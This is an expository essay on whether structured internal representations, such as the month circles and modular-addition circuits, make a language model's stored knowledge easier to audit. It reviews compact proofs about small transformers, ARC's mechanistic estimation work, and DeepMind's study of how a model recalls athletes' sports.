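# Why structured internal representations would make model knowledge easier to audit

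## The argument, and the two ways a network can store a fact

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. In the process it acquires facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. These facts are stored in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The weights have no index, so people can't look up what a model has stored about France. Instead, they usually ask the model questions and check its answers.

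How much an examiner can learn this way depends on how the network stores its facts. If every fact is stored separately in the weights, a correct answer about France is no evidence that the network is right about Peru, and the examiner has to check each fact individually. If many facts follow from one shared structure, the examiner can check the structure instead. This is the argument for structured representations inside AI models. Nobody appears to have published it in full. Its parts come from separate literatures on proofs about networks, how models recall facts, and how to edit those facts, and some parts have much better evidence than others.

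### What an audit asks

An audit, in the general sense that Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes from a recent book on the subject, is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against some claim, expectation or standard. When the subject is what a model knows, an auditor has four questions:

1. What does the model store?
2. How will it answer questions that nobody has tested?
3. If someone changed the model, for example with a knowledge edit (a targeted change to the weights meant to alter one fact), did the change do only what they meant?
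4. What did the examination miss?

Auditors can study a model's behaviour or its internals. Auditing behaviour means giving the model inputs and studying the outputs, and Diakopoulos treats the access this requires as the bare minimum. Auditing internals means examining the weights and the intermediate results of the computation, and sometimes the training data. The argument depends on this second kind of access, which is a real weakness because developers have security, privacy and intellectual property reasons to refuse it.

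A network's behaviour alone can mislead an auditor. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In under 1,000 training steps, the network got at least 99 percent of its training problems right. Its accuracy on problems kept out of training stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99 percent only after about 79,000. An auditor who tested it only on training problems would have given it nearly the same score at both points, although at the first it could do little more than repeat what it had seen. Testing it on new problems would reveal the difference, but the auditor would have to know which problems were new, and outsiders rarely see the full training set of a commercial language model.

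### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token with an embedding, a learned vector (a list of numbers), and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token position, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input.

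In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Researchers often credit the MLP with storing facts. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

In the input "The capital of France is", the final token is "is", and its embedding carries no information about France. Attention has to bring that information over from an earlier position, and some weights along the way have to supply Paris. Researchers find out where this happens by patching. They overwrite part of a hidden state with the values it would have had under a different input, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the answer changes. If overwriting one small region changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that region was carrying either the country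 or the city.

### Lookup storage and structured storage

In lookup storage, the vectors for France and Paris are arbitrary labels. The association between them is stored in a weight matrix, a grid of numbers that works roughly like a table. Research papers call this associative memory. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prevailing picture of how sequence models store isolated facts. Someone who studied the vectors without the matrix would learn nothing about which city goes with which country.

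In structured storage, facts share an arrangement or a rule, so an auditor can read many of them from few parts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues study one form, geometric memory, in which the positions of the learned vectors reflect how entities are related, even entities that never appeared together in training. In its simplest version, the network scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors together, with no table in between. They rate lookup as precise and geometric memory as approximate, and they warn that a geometry may also produce false associations. Structure therefore has a drawback for an auditor, because a model with a geometry can answer questions that no training text settled, and those answers can be wrong.

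For example, the question "Which month is *n* months after *m*?" has 12 × 12 = 144 cases if *n* runs from 1 to 12. If the model stores the answers in a lookup table, an auditor who checks 100 entries and finds them all correct still does not know whether the other 44 are correct. Sampling helps estimate the overall error rate, but if exactly one entry is wrong, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 31 percent of the time.

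Now suppose the model places the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with month *m* at 30*m* degrees, and answers by rotating 30*n* degrees from there. The rotation ends at 30(*m* + *n*) degrees, which is the correct month's position for any *m* and *n*. The auditor can therefore verify all 144 answers by checking twelve positions and one rule. This is hardly worth the trouble for 144 questions, since the auditor could ask them all. But with a thousand positions and a thousand possible steps, checking the positions and the rule would verify a million answers.

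This assumes that every answer passes through the circle. If the model also stores a few memorised answers elsewhere, and these sometimes override the rotation, the auditor has checked a mechanism that the model does not always use.

### Older forms of the idea

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn drew much the same contrast about minds in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They called human language systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". They compared this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a person can learn any one part without the rest. They explained the difference by saying that sentences and thoughts are built from reusable parts, and concluded that the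 mind could not be a neural network of the kind popular at the time.

They also conceded that vocabulary does fit the phrase-book model, which matters a good deal for auditing. A person can know what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" means. The names of capitals look more like vocabulary than grammar, so even a perfectly systematic mind would have to store many facts one by one.

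Two years earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had shown that a network could find structure in a set of facts. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) trained a network on 100 of the 104 family relationships in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Researchers at the time often gave each concept a random pattern of activity. Hinton objected that this loses the main benefit of representing concepts as patterns, which is that similar concepts can have similar patterns and so share what the network learns. His network learned its own patterns instead. After training, one unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family, though none of these was specified in the input. The network got all four held-out relationships right in one run and three in another. The test was tiny, but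 a table of the 100 training relationships would have had no basis for answering any of the four.

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) is the direct precursor of the months example. It represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, and applied a relation by multiplying the two. Paccanaro and Hinton tested this on the digits 0 to 9 and the nine operations from −4 to +4, with results wrapping around at ten. The system trained on 70 of the 90 resulting facts and then answered all 90 correctly. It had placed the digits about 36 degrees apart on a circle and represented the operations as rotations, which is very nearly how a person would have designed it by hand.

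The network arranged the digits around a circle, but not in counting order. Adding one meant a turn of about 108 degrees backwards. The layout is consistent, but an auditor looking for 0, 1, 2, 3 around the rim would not have recognised it. The rotations were also approximate, which led to errors on a larger problem. With 50 numbers and 350 of 450 facts used for training, one typical solution got 446 right. So an auditor who finds a circle still has to check that the rotations are accurate enough to land on the right number every time.

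### The months in real language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the months in a circle, and the weekdays in another, and confirmed this in Llama 3 8B. On the 144 questions, Llama 3 8B got 143 right, Mistral 7B got 125 and GPT-2 got 10. Since GPT-2 has the circle too, having it evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with the months.

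Engels and colleagues tested whether the two stronger models used their circles by moving the hidden state for the starting month to a different point on the circle. In early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state, which is good evidence that the circle carries the month. But to isolate the effect, they had also replaced everything outside the circle with an average, because the model might have backup routes to the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the circle is enough to steer the answer, but not that every ordinary answer depends on it or that the model gets from August to February by rotating around it.

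In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the next version of Llama, Llama-3.1-8B. They found the circle at the position of the month's name, but no reliable circle at the final position when the model combines month and number. There, the model uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August" it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 in one MLP layer, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the hidden state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it answers such questions without the patch.

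An auditor who had found the circle and assumed the rotation would have certified all 144 answers, but the model gets 82 percent of them right. Most of its errors come where the answer passes the end of the year, as in two months after December. The rotation account gives no reason to expect errors there, since December is a point like any other on a circle. The addition account does, because the model has to convert a sum of 14 into 2, for February. Feucht and colleagues also tried steps of more than twelve months, such as twenty months after October. Among the month questions that the model answered wrongly, patching recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of interventions, so the fault often lay in the conversion.

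For an auditor, this is bad news about the circle but fairly good news about structure. The model uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums, and most of it sits in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that MLP layer. The sums in the 144 questions run only from 2 to 24, so someone who had verified the adder would have 23 conversions from sum to month left to check. Neither the addition nor the conversion is fully understood, though. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent rather than to zero, and how the model converts a sum into a month remains unexplained.

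### The argument as four premises

Put as a list, the argument runs:

1. Facts that follow from a shared structure take less to describe than the same facts one by one.
2. An auditor can check a short description in full, but can only sample a long list.
3. A rule that the auditor has checked predicts the answers to questions nobody has tested.
4. Models do store knowledge in this way.

If the first three premises are true, structured knowledge *would* be easier to audit. The argument applies to the models people use now only if the fourth is also true. If the fourth is false, the argument becomes a reason to build models differently.

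Counting supports the claim that structure is shorter for the months, but not in general. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that a lookup table grows with the number of associations, while a geometry grows with the number of entities times the number of coordinates each one needs. The months have many associations among few entities, but capitals have only one association per country, so a geometry would save nothing for them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found networks learning a geometry when it was no shorter than the table, so an auditor who finds structure cannot assume there is less to check.

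Some models are already designed so that people can check all of their reasoning in advance. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) describes models that send each input to one of a fixed, finite set of formulas, which a person can verify before deployment. Rival designs generate a new formula for each input, so there is no formula to inspect until an input arrives. The finite set exists because designers built it in, and an ordinary language model is not guaranteed to have one.

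An experiment with small image-generating networks suggests that conventional training does not always produce structure unprompted. Sheppard and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kumar and others, using networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour, so the finished image shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which drew a butterfly, had evolved through people picking images they liked on a website, and its internal units showed simple, symmetric patterns. Another, trained conventionally to copy the butterfly, produced a nearly identical image from irregular, asymmetric parts. So even a complete record of a network's behaviour can fail to show how orderly its internals are. Sheppard and colleagues also showed that an added training objective can push a network towards the orderly version, which would help if the fourth premise turns out to be false.

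The nearest thing to a full statement of the argument is probably *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. They argue that testing is not enough, because two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. They do not argue that structured knowledge is easier to verify. They also expect that the programs networks learn are often a mixture of partial programs and rules of thumb. If they are right, that is a problem for anyone hoping to find one clean rule.

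Nine cases bear on the premises:

| Case | Premise | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| A small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers | 1, 2 | Whether understanding the internals shortens a proof that covers every input |
| Athletes and their sports | 4 | Whether researchers can find structure in ordinary stored facts |
| Memorised graphs | 1, 4 | Whether structure appears unprompted, and whether it is any shorter |
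| Arbitrary facts with one reading mechanism | 2 | How much a shared mechanism helps when the facts have no pattern |
| One linear map per relation | 3, 4 | Whether a single map gives the right answers for new subjects |
| Changing one fact | 3 | Whether the facts that should follow from an edit do follow |
| A model whose knowledge forms a ring | 3 | Whether knowing the structure helps to foresee an edit's side effects |
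| Street maps and planetary orbits | 4 | Whether accurate predictions are a sign of the right structure |
| Whole language models | 2, 4 | How much of this auditors can use on deployed systems |

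## Proving what a small transformer does: finding the largest of four numbers

The best evidence that structure reduces the computation needed to check a model comes from networks much simpler than a language model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (June 2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They worked out how the networks do this and used that knowledge to prove how often the networks are right, with far less computation than testing every input. This is an early result, and researchers have since tried the method on harder tasks with mixed success.

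Four numbers from 0 to 63 make 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues could run all of them and compare every proof with the networks' actual results. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and on average these got 99.92 percent of all inputs right. Each network has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP, and about 8,300 weights.

### How the network finds the largest number

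The network gives its answer at the last of the four positions. The attention head assigns each number a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and computes a weighted average of the information about the numbers. A second set of weights turns that average into a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The last number can also affect the scores directly, without passing through attention.

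How much attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size. Each increase of 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, whatever the last number is. If the input is 17, 50, 3, 48, then 50 gets about twelve times as much attention as 48, or 92 percent of the total, and the other two get practically none. Even with one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets 53 percent. The network then copies the numbers it attended to, so attention to 50 mostly raises the score of the answer 50. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly matter.

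Attention in these networks has a shared structure with a short description. One pattern, in which attention rises with a number's size, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. A list of 64 values therefore describes the attention almost as well as the full grid of 64 × 64 = 4,096 values, which has one value for each pairing of the last number with another number.

### What a proof costs

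Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy, meaning that a particular network is right on at least some percentage of all inputs. The proof has two parts. One is a program that computes a number from the network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. People write the argument once, and it is short. The rest of the proof is a record of running the program on the particular network, so the number of arithmetic operations is a good measure of the proof's length and roughly of how much computation an auditor needs to check it.

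A program that always returns zero satisfies the argument and is useless. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy at the greatest possible cost. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including the brute-force one, on each of the 151 networks. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
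| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof works because attention returns a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't push the network's output further off than the worst of them would alone. For the input 17, 50, 3, 48, the proof only has to check simpler inputs that have the same largest number, the same last number, and only one other number, either 17 or 3. If the network gets all of those right, it must get the original right. Each simpler input has at most three different numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64. The proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

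Gross and colleagues count every input that the argument can't settle as a mistake, even though the network may answer it correctly. An auditor who wanted the exact accuracy could run the network on the remaining 790,000 or so inputs and still do only about a twentieth of the brute-force work.

The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention rises with size. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst of them is present. It works out the worst effect of the direct path once, instead of separately for each combination. This reduces the computation by another factor of sixteen, but the guarantee drops to 70.2 percent.

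The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how the worst case is calculated. Suppose two quantities both depend on the largest number. A careless calculation might treat that number as 50 in one quantity and 12 in the other, which is impossible for any real input. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving most of the shared variation into one of the two quantities before looking for the worst case. Without this step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9 percent accuracy.

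The cubic proof would save more computation on longer inputs. Ten numbers instead of four would give more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs, too many for anyone to run, while the formula for the proof's computation implies only about six times as much work. Gross and colleagues also checked their method on another 604 networks trained on lists of different lengths. They chose four numbers for the main study because that was the longest list they could feasibly brute-force, and with longer lists they would have no exact figure to compare the guarantee with.

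### Why small errors ruin a proof

In the last column of the table, Gross and colleagues try to measure how much of a network each proof leaves unexplained. They count the numbers someone would still have to fill in by observation to describe the network's behaviour completely, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion numbers. The sub-cubic proof leaves about 8,000. Proofs that use more understanding generally leave less unexplained and are shorter, as one would expect from the first two premises.

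Still, 8,000 is about the number of weights in the network. By understanding how the network works, the auditor can avoid running millions of inputs, but not examining its weights. Gross and colleagues also couldn't find an efficient way to check the copying step without multiplying out its matrices. They suspect this is partly because they don't know how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 coordinates.

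A more serious problem is the small part of the weights that fits no known pattern. The attention scores are a product of several matrices, each with a strong regular part and a small remainder. The remainders have little effect on the real product, but confirming this directly means multiplying everything out, which is the computation the short proof was meant to avoid. The alternative is to bound each remainder separately and assume that they combine in the worst possible way. That gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless.

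A single loose bound can remove almost all of a proof's guarantee. One of the short proofs guarantees that the model answers correctly on at least 63 percent of inputs. When Gross and colleagues used a cruder bound on the remainder in the direct path, which hardly affects the model's answers, the guarantee fell to about 57 inputs out of 16.8 million.

Depth should make this worse. Suppose each layer of a network adds one unit of error and can at most double the error it receives. After ten layers the worst case is 1,023 units, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. A proof has to allow for that worst case unless someone can show why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. If they are right, the second premise needs a qualification, because although an auditor can check a short description in full, the description never matches the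 network exactly, and checking the difference may take as much work as checking the network without a description.

### Modular addition: memorising first, calculating later

The division network in the previous section memorised its training problems long before it could solve new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. It also happens in networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as months do after December. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out most of the method that such a network learns. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a variant that adds modulo 59 and tried to prove that its method works.

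The network places each number on several circles. Adding one to a number moves it 12/59 of a full turn around one circle and 18/59 around another. To add *a* and *b*, the network scores every candidate answer *c* based on the angle between *c* and *a* + *b*. On a circle with step *k*, the score is roughly the cosine of *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

One circle wouldn't be enough. On the circle with steps of 12/59 of a turn, five steps come to 60/59 of a turn, almost back at the start, so an answer that is wrong by five scores 99.4 percent as much as the right one. On the circle with steps of 18/59, the same wrong answer lands nearly opposite the right one and gets a strongly negative score. Adding up the scores from four circles lets the network separate the right answer from all the others.

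An auditor who could confirm this from the weights would have verified all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums. The MLP was the obstacle, because earlier researchers could describe its inputs and outputs but had to run it on every input to check the description. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes a rectangle, and the total area is the cosine that the network needs. The size of the gaps between the rectangles and the curve sets an upper limit on the error for every input at once.

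Yip and colleagues could prove only a loose bound on the error. It allows an error of 48 to 70 percent of the quantity the neurons are computing, depending on the circle, while the real error is 3 to 5 percent. Any bound under 100 percent is evidence that the explanation has captured something. But this one covers only one step of the calculation and doesn't guarantee that even a single sum comes out right, although the network gets every sum right. They trace part of the gap between the bound and the real error to neighbouring rectangles whose errors partly cancel. They don't know how to account for this cancellation without much more computation, which is much the same difficulty as with the remainders in the largest-of-four network.

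They also found that inferring the mechanism from the outputs can mislead. A network can add on a circle in two known ways. In the "clock" method, it multiplies its inputs together. In the "pizza" method, it averages the two points, which gives a weak signal when they are on opposite sides. The main part of this network's MLP uses the pizza method, and a weaker second signal in the same neurons compensates when the points are on opposite sides. Yet the clock formula fits the network's scores better, explaining 98 percent of their variation against 86 percent for the pizza formula. As with the months in Llama, an auditor could correctly identify the circle and still be wrong about how the network uses it.

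### Group operations: the same score, but only half can be verified

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members, where every combination can be undone. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used a harder group, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks take two rearrangements and output the result of doing both, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

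Two other teams had already published conflicting explanations of networks trained on this task. Wu and colleagues found that neither explanation was enough to prove anything useful about accuracy. They then found a more detailed structure that both teams had missed and that accounted for the observations of both.

Their proof is close to the ideal of checking one rule instead of many answers. First they build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Its symmetry makes all 14,400 inputs equivalent, so running it on one input shows whether it is right on all of them. Then they calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer's idealised score beats every other by more than that difference, the real network must also get it right.

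The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The difference is small here, but it grows for larger groups of numbers. Of the 100 networks tested, the proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 and almost nothing for about half. Trying every input showed that every network was 100 percent accurate.

Wu and colleagues could see that the weights departed from the structure in many of the failures. For example, a vector that should have been the same throughout a circuit varied, and networks with this fault also had larger weights and a higher loss, the quantity that training minimises. So networks with the same design, task and perfect score can differ in whether an auditor can verify them with little computation. This weakens the fourth premise, because training produced the clean version only about half the time, even on a task with an elegant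 solution.

The proofs also revealed a mistake that experiments on the network's internals had not. One of the earlier teams had supported its explanation by intervening on the network and observing the effect, the same general approach as patching. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. They conclude that such experiments may refute an explanation but are weaker evidence in favour of one. By contrast, a proof that guarantees nothing does not show that the explanation is wrong, because the person writing the proof might have been too pessimistic somewhere.

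### Estimates instead of guarantees

If worst-case assumptions make the proofs fail, one option is to stop making them, as Gross and colleagues suggest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made this a research programme. It wants methods that predict how well a network performs by reasoning from its weights, and it accepts that the predictions won't be guaranteed.

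ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, defines an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the quantity that training minimised. "Mechanistic" means that the estimate is derived from the model's structure, not from running the model on examples. In practice, ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss. A crude estimate is easy to make, such as guessing that a model choosing between ten options is right 10 percent of the time. ARC uses two tests to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

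The practical test compares the estimate reasoned from the weights with one from random sampling of inputs, to see which gets closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some method can always do at least as well as sampling, provided it gets suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

The stricter test, surprise accounting, is closer to a definition of understanding. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Every check in an explanation that could easily have come out differently adds surprise, as does anything still surprising about the model's accuracy once the explanation is known. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. An explanation that only lists thousands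 of coincidences fails, even if every item is true.

ARC works through this for a network with ten parameters. The network reads two numbers and has to say which is the second-largest, that is, the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, which reads its input one number at a time and updates a hidden state as it goes, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The possible inputs form a plane, which the network divides into six wedges, with a simple linear formula in each. The accounting goes as follows:

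- Checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1, costs 14 bits.
- In four wedges, the answer is right if one coefficient is larger than the other. That costs 4 bits.
- In the other two wedges, the two coefficients have to be almost equal, and they are, to about one part in 2¹¹. That costs 11 bits each, or 22.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training had to do, because training would have had to find the near-equality in the last two wedges. The slight remaining inequality also predicts the error rate of one in 13,000. Establishing this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs, while the calculation took a few operations.

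The method scales badly because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps, and checking them one by one would take more bits than the weights contain. ARC avoided this problem by exploiting approximate symmetries in a network with 32 parameters, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. It roughly matched sampling and believes that it more or less understands the network. ARC has not managed to explain the next network it studied in depth, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 percent accurate.

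ARC found that several of the trained network's 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest number when one particular position is left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to any of them. Eleven of the 16 remain mostly unexplained. ARC asked others to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling can, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough.

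ARC's standard requires deriving the network's behaviour from its weights and then its accuracy from that behaviour, and nobody appears to have met it yet. People who took up the challenge online have described more of the mechanism. One found that the activity of four neurons depends almost entirely on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network becomes 100 percent accurate if every input except the top two is set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron seriously harms its performance. These are good descriptions of what the neurons do, but they stop short of the derivations ARC requires.

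ARC has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, estimates the average output of such networks. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best methods beat sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes using less than a hundredth as much. They do even better on rare outputs, which is useful to an auditor because random tests usually miss rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that such failures can become much more common when a model receives new kinds of input.

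Random networks contain no knowledge to audit, though. The methods start by assuming that activity inside the network roughly follows a bell curve, and training can create the kind of departures from that curve that they don't track. ARC also reports that the methods break down as networks get deeper, and has opened a contest to improve them. One contestant, jamesrahenry, writes in *predicting a network without running* that plain sampling, done carefully, was still the best approach in the contest's first phase.

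### The distance to a language model

The proofs by Gross, Yip and Wu and their colleagues all required people to study a particular kind of network and write an argument for it by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that describes a model's hidden states at many layers using one shared list of features. A general recipe could then turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, the recipe gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, because the errors are too large by the time they have passed through every layer.

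Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30 percent of the total at a typical neuron. Penalising the overlap during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. This suggests that some of the overlap comes from the description rather than the model, and that better descriptions could lower the bounds.

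Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, address a more limited problem in models that people use, such as GPT-2. They prove limits on how far a readable stand-in for part of a model can differ from the original when someone replaces words in the input with synonyms. They work one layer at a time because the software can't yet handle a full model, and in GPT-2 the stand-ins get less faithful in later layers. Even a perfect result would certify only that the stand-in is accurate, not that what the model has stored is true.

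To prove that a model's answers are right, an auditor also needs a definition of the right answer. The tasks in this section have unusually short definitions. One line is enough to define the largest of four numbers, or the sum of two numbers modulo 59. But the only definition of the right capital for every country is a list of countries and capitals, so a proof that a model knows them all would have to be at least as long as that list, however neatly the model had arranged them. Short proofs of correctness are therefore possible only when the facts themselves follow a rule and the model's representation of them does too. For other facts, structure might still help an auditor find out what the model has stored, but somebody has to find the structure first, and an early attempt to find it for athletes and their sports failed.

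## Looking up athletes' sports: stored facts that resisted explanation

In December 2023, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts about how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They wanted to explain the recall in terms of individual neurons, the units inside an MLP layer. After six or seven person-months, they knew where in the model the recall happens and could read off the result. They couldn't explain how the neurons produce it and came to suspect that there was little to explain.

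They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. Each prompt gave one worked example, about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They took athletes in baseball, basketball and American football from the database Wikidata, and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. They chose this threshold to exclude lucky guesses, which are common when there are only three sports to choose from.

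The study uses sports because a person's name gives little indication of which one they play. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to identify the player, so the model has to combine the two and then retrieve a fact specific to that person.

### From a name to a sport

The team found three stages:

1. Attention in the first two layers (0 and 1) brings the first name to the position of the surname. For names of two tokens, the result is close to a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
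2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a hidden state from which the sport can be read.
3. Attention in later layers, especially one attention head in layer 16, carries the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

The third stage was simple. The team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear probe, which scores each sport by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The probe was right for 98 percent of the athletes. Other researchers had already found linear readouts for a range of relations, but the team built this one directly from the attention head's weights, without training it on examples.

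The same probe was correct about 90 percent of the time on the hidden state after layer 6. It worked nearly as well when the model was given only the athlete's name. So the model looks up the sport whenever it processes the name, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

The team then removed almost everything except the five MLP layers of the second stage, which have about 50,000 neurons in total. Google DeepMind reports that what remained still gave the right sport for 86 percent of athletes with two-token names. That is far better than guessing, so most of the lookup must happen in those layers.

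### Two theories of the lookup

The five layers have to respond to the combination of first and last names, which requires a logical AND. If they only passed the sum of the two names to the probe, each name would add a fixed amount to the basketball score, and the scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Any cut-off that both real players passed would then let through at least one of the invented ones.

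A single neuron can do this. If it adds 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtracts 1, and outputs zero whenever the total is negative, then it is active only when both names are present. With one such neuron per athlete, the network would be easy to read but very wasteful. The team therefore tested a version in which athletes share neurons, but each neuron still detects its combinations directly from the names. It made three predictions, and all of them failed:

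- The MLP layers should work independently of each other. In fact, cutting the connections between them did significant damage, especially the connections leading out of layer 2.
- A neuron that detects Michael Jordan should help with everything the model knows about him. The team took nine facts about him and switched off the neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate overlap was between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympics.
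- The neurons that feed the readout should do the combining themselves. The median neuron did only about 23 percent of it, and the rest had already happened in earlier layers.

The Michael Jordan result is discouraging for an auditor because it means no single group of neurons holds all of the model's information about him.

The other theory was "hash and lookup". A hash function turns each input into a random-looking code, so that even similar inputs get unrelated codes. On this theory, the early MLP layers scramble each name into its own code, and the later ones use that code to look up the sport. The sport should then be unreadable during the scrambling and become readable all at once afterwards. Instead, it became readable fairly gradually, although with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. If the early layers only scrambled names, they should also respond equally to real athletes'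 names and invented combinations of those names, but they responded more strongly to the real ones.

Some evidence did favour the theory, since most MLP layers went 60 to 70 percent of the way towards destroying the additive structure of the names, as a hash would. A mixture of scrambling and gradual lookup fits all of these results, but the team found this explanation extremely hard to falsify because it would fit almost any other results too.

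The researchers did find one neuron, in layer 5, that was related to baseball. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model was clearly using it. But it was also active on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". An auditor could accurately label it "baseball" for these 1,500 athletes, but that label would be wrong for other text.

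### When the explanation is as long as the list

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind argues that we should expect this kind of failure. It defines pure memorisation as a task in which past examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell you which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalisation task, by contrast, the examples reveal rules that help with new cases.

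The argument depends on the difference between microfeatures and macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", applies to one example or a few closely related ones, while a macrofeature, such as "has the first name George", is shared by many. Researchers who explain a network usually look for macrofeatures in its intermediate steps and show how the network computes later ones from earlier ones. In an image classifier, for instance, they might find neurons that detect edges, and later neurons that combine edges into shapes.

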